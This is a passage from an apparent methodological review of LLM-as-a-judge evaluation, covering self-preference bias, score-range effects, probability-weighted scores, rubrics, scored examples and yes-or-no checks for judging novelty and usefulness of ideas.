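A result of zero means the judge favours machine text exactly as much as people do. In Tutone and colleagues' data, the result for novelty is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 points. Treating the errors in the four averages as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the evidence of bias is good. For usefulness the evidence is weak, because the result is 0.45 with an interval from about −0.1 to 1.0, and the judge hadn't seen the prompts.

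The answer also depends on whose ratings supply $\bar{h}$. In Ismayilzada and colleagues' study, the judges' extra preference for machine stories on originality was 3.15 points compared with the experts, but 0.90 compared with the non-experts. Both figures show a bias, but it looks severe when experts are the standard and modest when non-experts are.

The test assumes that one point on the judge's scale equals one point on the human raters' scale. A judge that exaggerates every difference would fail it without favouring either group. Tutone and colleagues' judge probably didn't do this on novelty, because its scores for the human stories were only slightly more spread out than the human raters' scores. It would have had to stretch differences almost fivefold to turn the raters' difference of 0.15 into its own 0.70. When the spreads differ more, a better test is a regression that predicts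 the judge's score from the human score and the type of author. This works only if the human scores are reliable, because noisy scores can make a real difference in quality look like bias.

A judge that favours machine text may be responding to its polish, its length, or its resemblance to the judge's own writing, and the bias alone doesn't show which. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models score sets of story constraints, which have no prose style. When the judges didn't know who had chosen a set, they did not favour their own choices. This suggests that style may account for much of the apparent self-preference in other studies, though better writing could too.

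A direct test would be to have a model rewrite human ideas at greater length without changing their substance, then ask people and the judge to score the two versions. If the judge's scores rise more than people's, it is overrating the writing. The same test would help with research ideas, where human and machine proposals also differ in style.

The judges that favoured machine-written stories or answers in these studies were large or closed models, or specialised scorers, so any conclusion about small open judges is an inference. A small judge might rely more on surface features because it has learned less about what makes an idea new or workable. But Qwen 3 8B, one of Norman and colleagues' judges, had almost no length bias on chatbot answers, so small models don't necessarily reward length.

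## How the score scale changes agreement

Published studies have judges score on scales of 1 to 5, 1 to 7, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, often without giving a reason for the choice. A small judge scoring open-ended answers can give noticeably different results when only the range changes. For some tasks, though, a judge's scores on one scale are nearly the same as its rescaled scores on another, so the choice hardly matters.

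### What a scale fixes

The range runs from the lowest to the highest score the judge may give. The number of steps depends on which scores it may use in between, so a scale from 0 to 5 has six steps in whole numbers and 51 with one decimal place. The midpoint is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 0 on a scale from −3 to 3, while a scale from 1 to 10 has no whole-number midpoint. Labels tell the rater what the points mean, and the same number can have different labels on different scales. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave human raters two seven-point scales on which a 4 meant "neutral" for sentiment but "moderately toxic" for toxicity.

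To convert a score $x$ from a scale that runs from $a$ to $b$ to one that runs from $a'$ to $b'$, researchers normally use

$$x' = a' + (x-a)\,\frac{b'-a'}{b-a}$$

A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 corresponds to 75 on a scale from 0 to 100, since both are three quarters of the way up. A language model's scores may not match in this way. A plausible but untested explanation is that the model predicts which number is likely to follow each prompt, and people use numbers differently on different scales. For example, four stars out of five is a good review, while 75 out of 100 is a middling mark in many schools. A model that learned from both kinds of text might give the same idea a 4 on the first scale and an 85 on the second.

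### Six judges on three ranges

Li and colleagues changed the score range and tried to keep everything else the same. They took 25 items from each of six benchmarks, which cover sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, news summaries (SummEval) and chatbot answers (MT-Bench). Twelve graduate students and six models scored all 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The students used each range in a separate session, about a week or more apart. Both students and models could use fractions, so they could give 3.7 out of 5 as well as 74 out of 100. The table gives the absolute-agreement ICC between each judge and the students' average.

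| Judge | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.784 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.744 | 0.728 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.731 | 0.684 | 0.714 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.696 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.596 | 0.592 | 0.643 |
| Average of the six judges' scores | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues conclude that agreement is highest on the 0-to-5 scale, but Mistral-7B, the only small open model of the six, had its highest ICC on the 0-to-100 scale. Its average error was also lowest on that scale, at 20.2% of the range compared with 21.7% on the 0-to-5 scale.

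Mistral-7B's advantage on the 0-to-100 range is only about 0.05, though, and another run might remove it. When Li and colleagues changed only the temperature, Llama-3.3-70B's ICC varied between 0.694 and 0.753 on the 0-to-10 range, and Gemini's varied between 0.704 and 0.784 on the 0-to-100 range. GPT-4o's ICC was at least 0.16 higher than Mistral-7B's on every range, so using a better model would help far more than using a better range.

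The poor result for the 0-to-10 scale looks more solid, because five of the six judges did worst on it. But all six were compared with the same human scores, which seem to be part of the problem. Li and colleagues also analysed the six men and the six women separately. The reliability of the men's average fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, while the women's stayed at about 0.93. The models' agreement with the men fell by 0.088, but their agreement with the women fell by only 0.026. A few people who used the 0-to-10 scale inconsistently could have caused most of the drop, and a different panel might not show it.

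The pooled figures are also a poor measure of how well these judges score quality. Items from the six tasks vary in ways that are easy to agree on, such as whether a sentence is hateful, and this variation raises the ICC. Of the six tasks, rating chatbot answers and rating summaries are the most similar to judging ideas, and the averaged judges did much worse on both.

| Task | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
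|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

With 25 items per task, each of these figures has a margin of error of nearly 0.3, so they can't show that a 0 to 5 scale is best for summaries or that a 0 to 10 scale is best for chatbot answers.

### Agreement across ranges

Li and colleagues also compared each model with itself. This required no human ratings, so they could use all 5,497 items in the full benchmarks. They converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the ICC across the three ranges. A judge that gave each item the same converted score on all three ranges would have an ICC of 1.

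| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.922 |
| Toxicity | 0.972 | 0.967 | 0.914 |
| Moral choices | 0.961 | 0.947 | 0.961 |
| Truthfulness | 0.921 | 0.863 | 0.705 |
| News summaries | 0.597 | 0.875 | 0.678 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.479 | 0.868 | 0.680 |

Mistral-7B was at least about as steady as the larger models on the first four tasks, but it was the least steady of the six judges on summaries and chatbot answers. Its ICC for chatbot answers was 0.479, which implies that less than half of the variation in its scores reflected stable differences between the answers. Model size can't fully explain this, since DeepSeek-V3.2 is far larger than Llama-3.3-70B and was much less steady on those two tasks.

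Some of this instability may have come from random sampling rather than the change of range, because the models ran at temperature 1 and a judge could give different scores in two runs on the same range. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* measured this kind of noise by having 12 judges score each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Only 40% to 50% of the ratings from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for judging, matched the judge's own most frequent rating for that response. The most consistent 70-billion-parameter judges reached 70% to 80%. Random sampling could therefore explain a good part of Mistral-7B's low figures. Li and colleagues didn't report how consistently it scored on a single range, so we can't tell how much of the instability came from changing the range.

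Two studies that used the same small model as a judge may not be comparable if their score ranges differed. Converting one set of scores to the other's range puts both in the same units, but it doesn't correct any differences in how the judge ranked the items.

### Finer steps and a misleading zero

Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the number of steps as well as the range. Ten models rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521, using four scales and three prompt lengths. Ten people had rated each sentiment sentence and 15 had rated each toxicity sentence, all on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the models' mean absolute error in points, after conversion to the human raters' scale.

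| Judge's scale | Scores allowed | Error, sentiment | Error, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | whole numbers | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | whole numbers | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | whole numbers | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The two finer scales had an average error of 0.44 points, compared with 0.55 for the two coarser ones. It would be easy to conclude that models judge better on a fine scale, but rounding alone can produce a gap like this. The human score is an average of 10 or 15 ratings, such as 3.4, and a judge limited to whole numbers can't match it exactly. If a judge's errors are roughly normal and rounding to the nearest point adds an independent error, then

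$$\text{MAE}_{\text{rounded}} \approx \sqrt{\text{MAE}^2 + \frac{1}{6\pi}}$$

Rounding would raise the finer scales' errors from about 0.325 to 0.40 for sentiment and from about 0.55 to 0.60 for toxicity. The observed errors on the 1-to-7 scale were 0.41 and 0.61. Rounding would therefore account for nearly all of the finer scales' advantage over the 1-to-7 scale, even if the models judged the sentences equally well on both.

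The −3 to 3 scale inflated toxicity scores by 0.31 points on average, although it has the same seven steps as 1 to 7 and worked just as well for sentiment. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that models treat zero as "neutral", which is correct for sentiment. When rating toxicity, however, a model may give a harmless sentence a zero because it seems neutral. That converts to 4 on the human scale, which means moderately toxic, when the right score is 1. Each such mistake adds three points, so making it on one sentence in ten would inflate the average by 0.3. Longer prompts that explained what the points meant reduced the problem.

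When Vaugrante and Hagendorff left out the −3 to 3 scale, changing the scale shifted a judge's average toxicity score by only 0.07 points. But the scale could still change which model looked best. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three of the ten models on the seven-point sentiment scales and between eighth and tenth on 0 to 100. Researchers should therefore compare judges on the scale their study will use.

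None of the ten models was a small open model. The closest to one was Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the largest average bias of the ten, at 0.16 points.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Li and colleagues recommend a range of 0 to 5, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff got their lowest errors on 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. In Li and colleagues' study, the averaged judges' error was 11.1% of the range on 0 to 5 and 11.5% on 0 to 100. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's, it was 8.5% on 1 to 7 and 7.2% on 0 to 100. The conflict is small because these differences are only 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points.

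The treatment of fractions can explain much of the remaining difference in agreement. Li and colleagues' 0-to-5 scale allowed scores such as 3.7, so it lost less precision to rounding than the 1-to-7 scale, which allowed only whole numbers. They didn't test a 0-to-5 scale limited to whole numbers.

The two studies also differed in which scales their human raters used. Li and colleagues' students used the same range as the models each time, so the results depend partly on how consistently people use each range. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's raters used only one scale, which isolates the effect on the models but doesn't show whether people and models would have agreed better if both had used the 0-to-100 scale.

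Which scale shows better agreement can also depend on the statistic used. For the summaries in Li and colleagues' study, the ICC was slightly higher on the 0 to 5 scale (0.582, compared with 0.567 on 0 to 100), while the average error was slightly lower on the 0 to 100 scale (9.7% of the range, compared with 10.0%). Only the ICC depends on how widely the scores are spread.

The task also matters. Sentiment and toxicity are properties of a single sentence, and people agreed well on them, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. Mistral-7B's scores were stable across score ranges when it rated toxicity but unstable when it rated the quality of an open-ended answer. Judging an idea's novelty or usefulness is more like rating answer quality, so the small effects that Vaugrante and Hagendorff found may understate how much the scale matters for ideas.

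### More steps break ties, but not always correctly

Small judges often give two texts the same score, and a scale with more steps might reduce these ties. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested this on 5,000 pairs of responses by checking how often a judge gave a higher score to the response that GPT-4 preferred. The table shows the share of ties, derived from the published figures, and how often the judge agreed with GPT-4 if a tie counts as half, so that guessing would get 50%.

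| Judge | Ties, 1 to 5 | Ties, 1 to 10 | Right, 1 to 5 | Right, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 27.1% | 71.4% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 47.1% | 30.9% | 64.5% | 65.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 62.2% | 39.7% | 60.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.8% | 22.9% | 53.9% | 54.1% |
| Selene 8B | 58.9% | 45.0% | 52.8% | 52.7% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 60.3% | 30.7% | 50.8% | 50.0% |

Using a ten-point scale instead of a five-point one removed many ties from every judge's scores, but only Llama 3 70B and Phi-4 became noticeably more accurate. For Llama 3 8B, the share of pairs it ranked in the right order rose by 10.1 percentage points, but the share in the wrong order rose by 9.8, so the extra distinctions it made were mostly noise.

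The spread of scores alone would wrongly suggest that the longer scale had helped. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people, and the judges' ratings were randomly sampled, which adds noise that a finer scale can pick up. They are still good evidence that a longer scale doesn't make a small judge more discerning.

### Scores weighted by probability

Open weights allow a different way of breaking ties, the probability-weighted scores that Narayanan used. Suppose a judge's probabilities are 0.5 for a 4, 0.3 for a 3 and 0.2 for a 5. At temperature 0 the judge writes 4. The probability-weighted score is

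$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 5 = 3.9$$

If the judge gives another idea a probability of 0.1 for a 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.4 for a 5, it writes 4 again, and the weighted score is 4.3. The two ideas have the same written score, but the second has a higher weighted score.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether the extra detail matches human preferences. Three small open judges and GPT-4o scored chatbot answers from 1 to 9 for overall quality. The test used 1,132 pairs of MT-Bench answers on which the human raters were unanimous, though many pairs had only one or two raters. The table shows how often each judge scored the preferred answer higher, counting ties as half.

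| Judge | Written score, no reasoning | Weighted score, no reasoning | Written score, after reasoning | Weighted score, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 83.2% | 81.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9% | 81.5% | 74.9% | 78.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 74.0% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 73.5% | 81.6% | 72.5% | 72.1% |

When the models judged without reasoning, weighting raised the small judges' accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points and GPT-4o's by less than 3. It brought Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-2-7B within two points of a much larger model without extra compute.

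Most of the gain came from pairs whose written scores tied. On RewardBench, another collection of answer pairs, Llama-3.1-8B's written scores tied on 35% of the pairs, and in 69% of those its weighted score was higher for the better answer. The model could therefore tell some answers apart even when it gave them the same written score. When Wang, Zhang and Choi rounded the weighted scores to whole numbers, accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 81.5% to 75.0%, so researchers who use this method should keep the decimals.

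With weighting, the number of steps on the scale also matters little. When the scale changed from 1–9 to 1–99, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's weighted scores on MT-Bench fell only from 81.5% to 81.3%. The accuracy of its written scores rose from 71.9% to 75.1%, still well below that of the weighted scores.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined both changes by asking for a score out of 100 and taking the weighted average, with judges from 2 to 70 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of pairs in which separate scores conflicted with a direct comparison fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study counts two equal scores as a conflict whenever the direct comparison picks a winner, so removing ties lowers the figure almost automatically. The figure also measures agreement between two ways of using one judge, not agreement with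 people.

### Why reasoning first makes the probabilities less useful

The small judges' weighted scores were 3 to 11 points less accurate when the judges wrote a short explanation first. Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this to a narrower spread of probabilities. Once a model has written that an answer is thorough but dull, it puts most of its probability on a score that fits that description. For Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, the standard deviation of the probabilities was 9.3% of the range without an explanation and 6.8% with one.

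A researcher who wants both reasoning and probabilities can run the judge several times, with a separate line of reasoning in each run. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) estimates each score's probability from how often it appears in such runs. Weighting the scores by these probabilities gives the same result as averaging the runs, but that result is only an estimate. With the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from the example above, single scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of 0.7/√10 = 0.22. Two ideas whose true weighted scores are 3.9 and 4.3 would often come out in the wrong order or nearly level. Reading the probabilities directly gives the exact weighted score in one run.

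### When weighting fails

The gain doesn't appear in every test. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* compared weighted scores with ordinary ones on a 1-to-10 scale, using two sets of human-rated answers, BiGGen Bench and FLASK. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human ratings.

| Judge | BiGGen, ordinary | BiGGen, weighted | FLASK, ordinary | FLASK, weighted |
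|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.47 | −0.06 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

Phi-4 gained slightly on one collection and lost slightly on the other. One reason may be that weighting mainly separates answers of similar quality. That matters a lot when picking the better of two answers, but has little effect on a correlation across thousands of answers that range from terrible to excellent.

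Qwen3 14B's weighted scores were useless on BiGGen Bench, although its ordinary scores were slightly better than Phi-4's. The study attributes this to badly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is that Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so a 10 begins with the same token as a 1. Software that reads only the first token would count a 10 as a 1. Phi-4 and the Llama 3 models treat 10 as one token, and their weighted scores worked. A scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 9 avoids this problem. Prometheus 2 gave no usable weighted scores in this study, but it did in Wang, Zhang and Choi's, where the software supplied the opening words of the judge's reply so that a number had to come next.

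Wang, Zhang and Choi's results also make it more likely that weighting partly explains why Narayanan found a higher correlation between Qwen2.5-7B and SummEval's experts than Laddha and colleagues did.

Weighting can't correct a judge that applies the wrong standard. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculated weighted scores for two open 27-billion-parameter judges on 320 SummEval summaries and rounded them to whole numbers. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between each judge and the experts' median rating.

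| Quality | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | −0.11 |

On fluency, both judges agreed with the experts less than expected by chance. The rubric required text with no formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case, which the judges may have penalised and the experts ignored. Using a weighted score makes the judges' ratings more precise but doesn't correct this kind of mistake.

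### Choosing a scale for novelty and usefulness

None of these experiments measured agreement on novelty or usefulness, so advice about either is an inference. The −3 to 3 scale is probably a bad choice for novelty. Like toxicity, novelty starts at none and goes up, and a judge could easily give an ordinary idea a zero, the midpoint, because it is neither good nor bad. Negative scores make more sense for usefulness, since an idea can do harm, but the prompt should say that zero means the idea makes no difference.

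The best-supported setup so far for a small open judge is a scale from 1 to 5 with a label for every point, weighted scores, and no written reasoning. This setup might also separate some of the research ideas that judges bunch together at 3 and 4 for novelty. Human raters should use the same scale and labels, so that differences in scores can't come from converting between scales.

A researcher can test how much the scale matters before collecting any human ratings. The judge scores about 100 ideas from 1 to 5 and again from 1 to 9, with weighted scores both times. These scores involve no random choice, so any difference between the two rankings must come from the change of scale and its labels. A low correlation means that the judge's ranking of many ideas depends on the scale, and the researcher would then need human ratings to decide whether either ranking is worth using.

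## How rubrics and examples change agreement

A scale from 1 to 5 with a label for every point is already a short rubric. Researchers often add definitions, instructions and scored examples to get the judge to score ideas as people do. Some of these additions bring its scores closer to human ratings, but others only make them stricter or more like other judges' scores. Most of the tests used large or closed models as judges, so applying their results to small open models is an inference unless a small open model is named.

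### The parts of a rubric

Suppose a researcher wants to score ideas for reducing food waste in school canteens. The table gives a short rubric for novelty and another for usefulness, with invented scores for the examples.

| Part | Novelty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | How much the idea differs from a supplied list of measures that canteens commonly use | How much of its current food waste a canteen serving 300 pupils would avoid by adopting the idea |
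| Score 1 | The same as a listed measure | Almost none |
| Score 2 | A listed measure with a small change | Less than a tenth |
| Score 3 | A listed measure used in a clearly different way | A tenth to a quarter |
| Score 4 | A new method that resembles a listed one | A quarter to a half |
| Score 5 | A method unlike any on the list | More than half |
| Steps | Name the closest listed measure, then score the difference | Name the cause of waste that the idea removes, then score the saving |
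| Rated examples | "Offer two portion sizes": 1. "Let classes bid for tomorrow's menu": 5 | "Offer two portion sizes": 4. "Let classes bid for tomorrow's menu": 2 |
| Yes-or-no check | Does the idea use a method missing from the list? | Does the idea deal with food that pupils now throw away? |

The definitions specify the comparison set for novelty and the purpose and setting for usefulness, which a bare question leaves open. Each of the two examples scores high on one quality and low on the other, which shows the judge that a novel idea need not be useful. A researcher can use any of these parts without the others. If there are several yes-or-no checks, the share of yes answers usually replaces the 1-to-5 score.

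### Definitions and score descriptions

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024), an early test, found little benefit from detailed instructions. It used eight collections of texts that people had rated on a total of 34 qualities, including fluency, logic and surprise. One prompt asked only how good a response was, a second named the quality to be judged, and a third added its definition and a description of each score. The table gives average Pearson correlations with the human ratings.

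| Judge | "How good is it?" | Quality named | Definition and score descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium (14B) | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Once the prompt named the quality being judged, adding the full rubric raised the correlations of the two smallest judges by 0.05 to 0.06 but made almost no difference for GPT-4 Turbo. Perhaps the smaller models needed the rubric to explain a word like "coherence", which GPT-4 Turbo could already interpret as people usually do. Phi-3 Medium doesn't fit this explanation, because it also counts as a small open model but did worse with the full rubric.

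The benefit also depended on the texts. When the prompt included the full rubric instead of just the criterion's name, the average correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.32 for one collection of stories and from 0.27 to 0.34 for another. For news summaries it rose by less than 0.01. Judging an idea is more like judging a story than a news summary, so a rubric may help more with novelty than the overall averages suggest. The full rubric added the definition and the score descriptions together, so the test can't separate their effects.

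Murugadoss and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no prompt, based on how predictable each text is to the model. For Mistral 7B, this measure correlated with the human ratings at 0.324, and the model's own ratings did no better even with the full rubric. Llama 3 8B's ratings with the full rubric did beat the measure, which correlated at 0.288 for that model.

These models are now old, but ten newer ones in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study showed a similar pattern. Longer prompts raised the judges' agreement with people on toxicity from an alpha of 0.910 to 0.941, but left agreement on sentiment at about 0.96, where it had little room to improve. Most of the rise on toxicity came with the longest prompt, which described every point on the scale and added more examples and a procedure to follow. Vaugrante and Hagendorff attribute much of the rise to the judges making fewer mistakes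 with the scale, which ran from −3 to 3. Those mistakes had inflated toxicity scores but not sentiment scores.

Detailed prompts can also change how strict a judge is without making it more accurate. The same ten models judged whether answers to 600 hard exam questions were correct, given the reference answers. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 81% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest, but their overall accuracy barely changed. A researcher who keeps every idea above a cut-off may therefore keep a different number after lengthening the rubric, even if the judge is no better at telling good ideas from bad.

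### Rated examples

Showing model judges a few scored answers produced the clearest gain in agreement with human raters on originality, a quality close to novelty. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, two small closed models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated the originality of students' solutions to design problems, such as how to reduce traffic congestion. At least three people with engineering training had already scored each solution. Without examples, the models' correlations with the human scores were 0.60 and 0.67. When the prompt included three other solutions to the same problem, with human scores of 1, 3 and 5, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.76.

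The study also analysed ratings from 72 people with science or engineering degrees, and the examples hardly helped them. Their individual ratings correlated with the original scores at 0.44 without examples and 0.47 with them. The two conditions used different random selections of solutions, but this small change suggests that neither selection was much easier to judge, so the models' improvement probably came from the examples.

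Part of the gain in agreement from adding examples may have come from comparing scores across problems. Suppose a judge scores solutions to traffic problems too generously and solutions to clean water problems too harshly. Examples for each problem would correct both errors and raise the correlation across all the solutions, even if the judge ranked the solutions to any one problem no better than before. A researcher who wants to pick the best ideas for a single problem should therefore calculate the correlation within each problem.

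A drawback of the examples was that the models gave almost the same score for every quality they rated. Besides originality, both models scored how clever, how uncommon and how remote from everyday ideas each solution was. With examples in the prompt, these scores correlated with originality at up to 0.99, compared with 0.45 to 0.67 in people's ratings. This may be because the examples showed only originality scores and the models gave all four ratings in one reply.

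The same thing could happen with novelty and usefulness. It is safer to score them in separate calls, each with its own examples, and then check how strongly the two sets of scores correlate. If they correlate much more strongly than the human raters' scores do, the judge is probably not distinguishing between the two qualities.

Examples don't help every model. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B score school essays on qualities such as organization and word choice. They started with prompts that scored one quality at a time, then added background information and three scored essays. Kendall's tau between GPT-4o and the human raters rose in all 13 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.11. For Llama, the changes ranged from −0.04 to +0.02. GPT-4o gained most on a set of essays where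 Llama had initially agreed with the raters more than GPT-4o had, so the additions may have corrected mistakes that Llama wasn't making.

A few scored examples may work about as well as many. When Huynh and colleagues cut the scored essays in the overall-quality prompts from 10–18 to three, Llama's tau changed by less than 0.02 on each of the three essay tasks. GPT-4o's tau fell by 0.05 on one task and changed by less than 0.02 on the others. This is useful for small judges, which may have more trouble with long prompts. But examples won't necessarily help a judge that gives everything the same score. In the counterspeech study, four models gave every reply a 1 under nearly every prompt, including those with scored examples.

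### Step-by-step instructions

There is little evidence that listing evaluation steps in a prompt improves agreement with people. *Agreement Without Alignment*, an October 2026 study, tested five closed models as judges (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite), first with the instructions that human raters had followed and then with evaluation steps added. On SummEval's news summaries, the judges' average score had a Kendall's tau of 0.501 with the experts' scores under the original instructions and 0.506 with the steps. On conversations about everyday topics, its Spearman correlation with human annotators' scores was 0.730 under the original instructions and 0.728 with the steps.

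On medical conversations, the judges agreed less with physicians when a standard prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict (macro-F1 of 0.619) than when they used the original instructions (0.681). The prompts also differed in other ways, so the explanation may not be the cause. But the small open judges in Wang, Zhang and Choi's study also lost accuracy when they explained first and the researchers used probability-weighted scores.

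Steps could still help when they direct the judge to something it would otherwise overlook. Asking the judge to name the closest existing measure, as in the novelty rubric above, makes it compare the idea with the list. Nobody has tested this with a small open judge. A researcher who relies on weighted scores could include the instruction without asking for a written answer.

### Yes-or-no checks

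Splitting a quality into several checks gives a judge simpler questions, but the researcher then has to combine the answers. A plain count weights every check equally, so an idea for reducing food waste could score 80% by passing four of five checks, even if it failed the check on whether it would save any food.

Huynh and colleagues tested this on 250 AI responses to written instructions. Three experts had scored each response overall from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it met each requirement. The table shows Kendall's tau between the judges' and the experts' answers to the same kind of question.

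| Judge | Overall score | Checks, one per call | Checks, all in one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.470 | 0.445 | 0.166 |

They conclude that splitting a quality doesn't reliably improve agreement. The table may make the checks look worse than they are, because the two kinds of question have different maximum values of tau. Yes-or-no answers contain many ties, while the judges' probability-weighted answers contain few. If people say yes to a share $p$ of the checks and the judge's answers never tie, even a perfect judge reaches only

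$$\tau_{\max} = \sqrt{2p(1-p)}$$

which is at most 0.71. For five equally common scores, the maximum is 0.89. If the correlations for checks come from individual answers, as the description of the method suggests, GPT-4o reached about 66% of the maximum on checks and 60% on overall scores. Splitting may therefore have cost nothing.

Differences in the maximum can't explain the large drop when the judges answered all the checks in one call. In that setup, their answers leaned heavily towards yes. A researcher with a small judge should therefore start with one check per call, even though it takes longer.

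*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tested how specific rubric criteria should be, using health questions and Qwen judges of several sizes. It compared no rubric, five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 narrower criteria that applied to many questions, and criteria that physicians had written for each question. The judge decided whether a response met each criterion, and software added up the points. The test was whether each judge scored a physician's response above a deliberately poor one.

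Judges were most accurate with criteria written for each question, and they were also more accurate with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric. The more general criteria produced many ties because judges often marked both responses as satisfying them. The most fine-grained rubrics helped across the Qwen judges, but Dhole does not conclude whether small models gained more or less than large ones.

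Other evidence weakly suggests that small models gain more from rubrics. The two smallest judges in the 2024 test gained more from a full rubric than GPT-4 Turbo did. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to write more precise criteria with a judge of 1.7 billion parameters than with judges of up to 32 billion, because the larger judges tolerated vague criteria. According to the survey, finer criteria help only if the judge can apply them reliably. A small judge may therefore benefit from more specific checks, provided they are no harder to apply.

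Dhole's test probably exaggerates the value of specific criteria. Qwen3-30B wrote the poor responses to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions, so they could be clear and accurate but still fail the physician's criteria. Specific criteria would not separate two serious ideas for reducing food waste as easily. The test also measured whether the judge preferred the physician's response, not whether its scores followed human ratings of quality.

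Someone also has to write the specific criteria, and a small model doesn't do this well without help. Dhole had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for health questions and Qwen3-4B score responses with them. These scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the scores Qwen3-4B gave using rubrics written by physicians. When Qwen3-14B was given 20 physician-written rubrics for similar questions as examples, the correlation rose to 0.55.

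Checks should also be worded so that yes always counts in the idea's favour, which avoids confusion over how to record a judgement. In a trial for *Agreement Without Alignment*, Claude Haiku 4.5 applied a criterion that a response passes only if it asks no follow-up questions. It correctly explained that a response failed because it asked such questions, but then marked the criterion as met.

### Clearer wording and closer agreement

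Judges may disagree because a rubric is ambiguous, so clearer wording ought to help. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested whether this also brings them closer to people. Claude Opus 5.5 split each rubric into separate clauses, and the five judges marked each clause as passed or failed for a sample of texts. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, adding examples where all five had given the same verdict. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses. The procedure used no human ratings. These are the results for the summaries:

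| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069, with a 95% interval of 0.046 to 0.092. Agreement with the experts changed by −0.007, with an interval of −0.037 to 0.021, so a large improvement is unlikely. On the medical and everyday conversations, the rewriting did not clearly change either kind of agreement.

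Clarifying a rubric can make judges agree more with each other while making some of them agree less with human raters. Suppose a novelty rubric says that an idea should be "uncommon". Some judges take this to mean rare in everyday life, and others take it to mean rare among the answers in the study. An editor who sees only their disagreement might rewrite the rubric to specify the first meaning. The judges will then agree with each other, but if the human raters had the second meaning in mind, the judges that had been using it will now agree less with the human raters.

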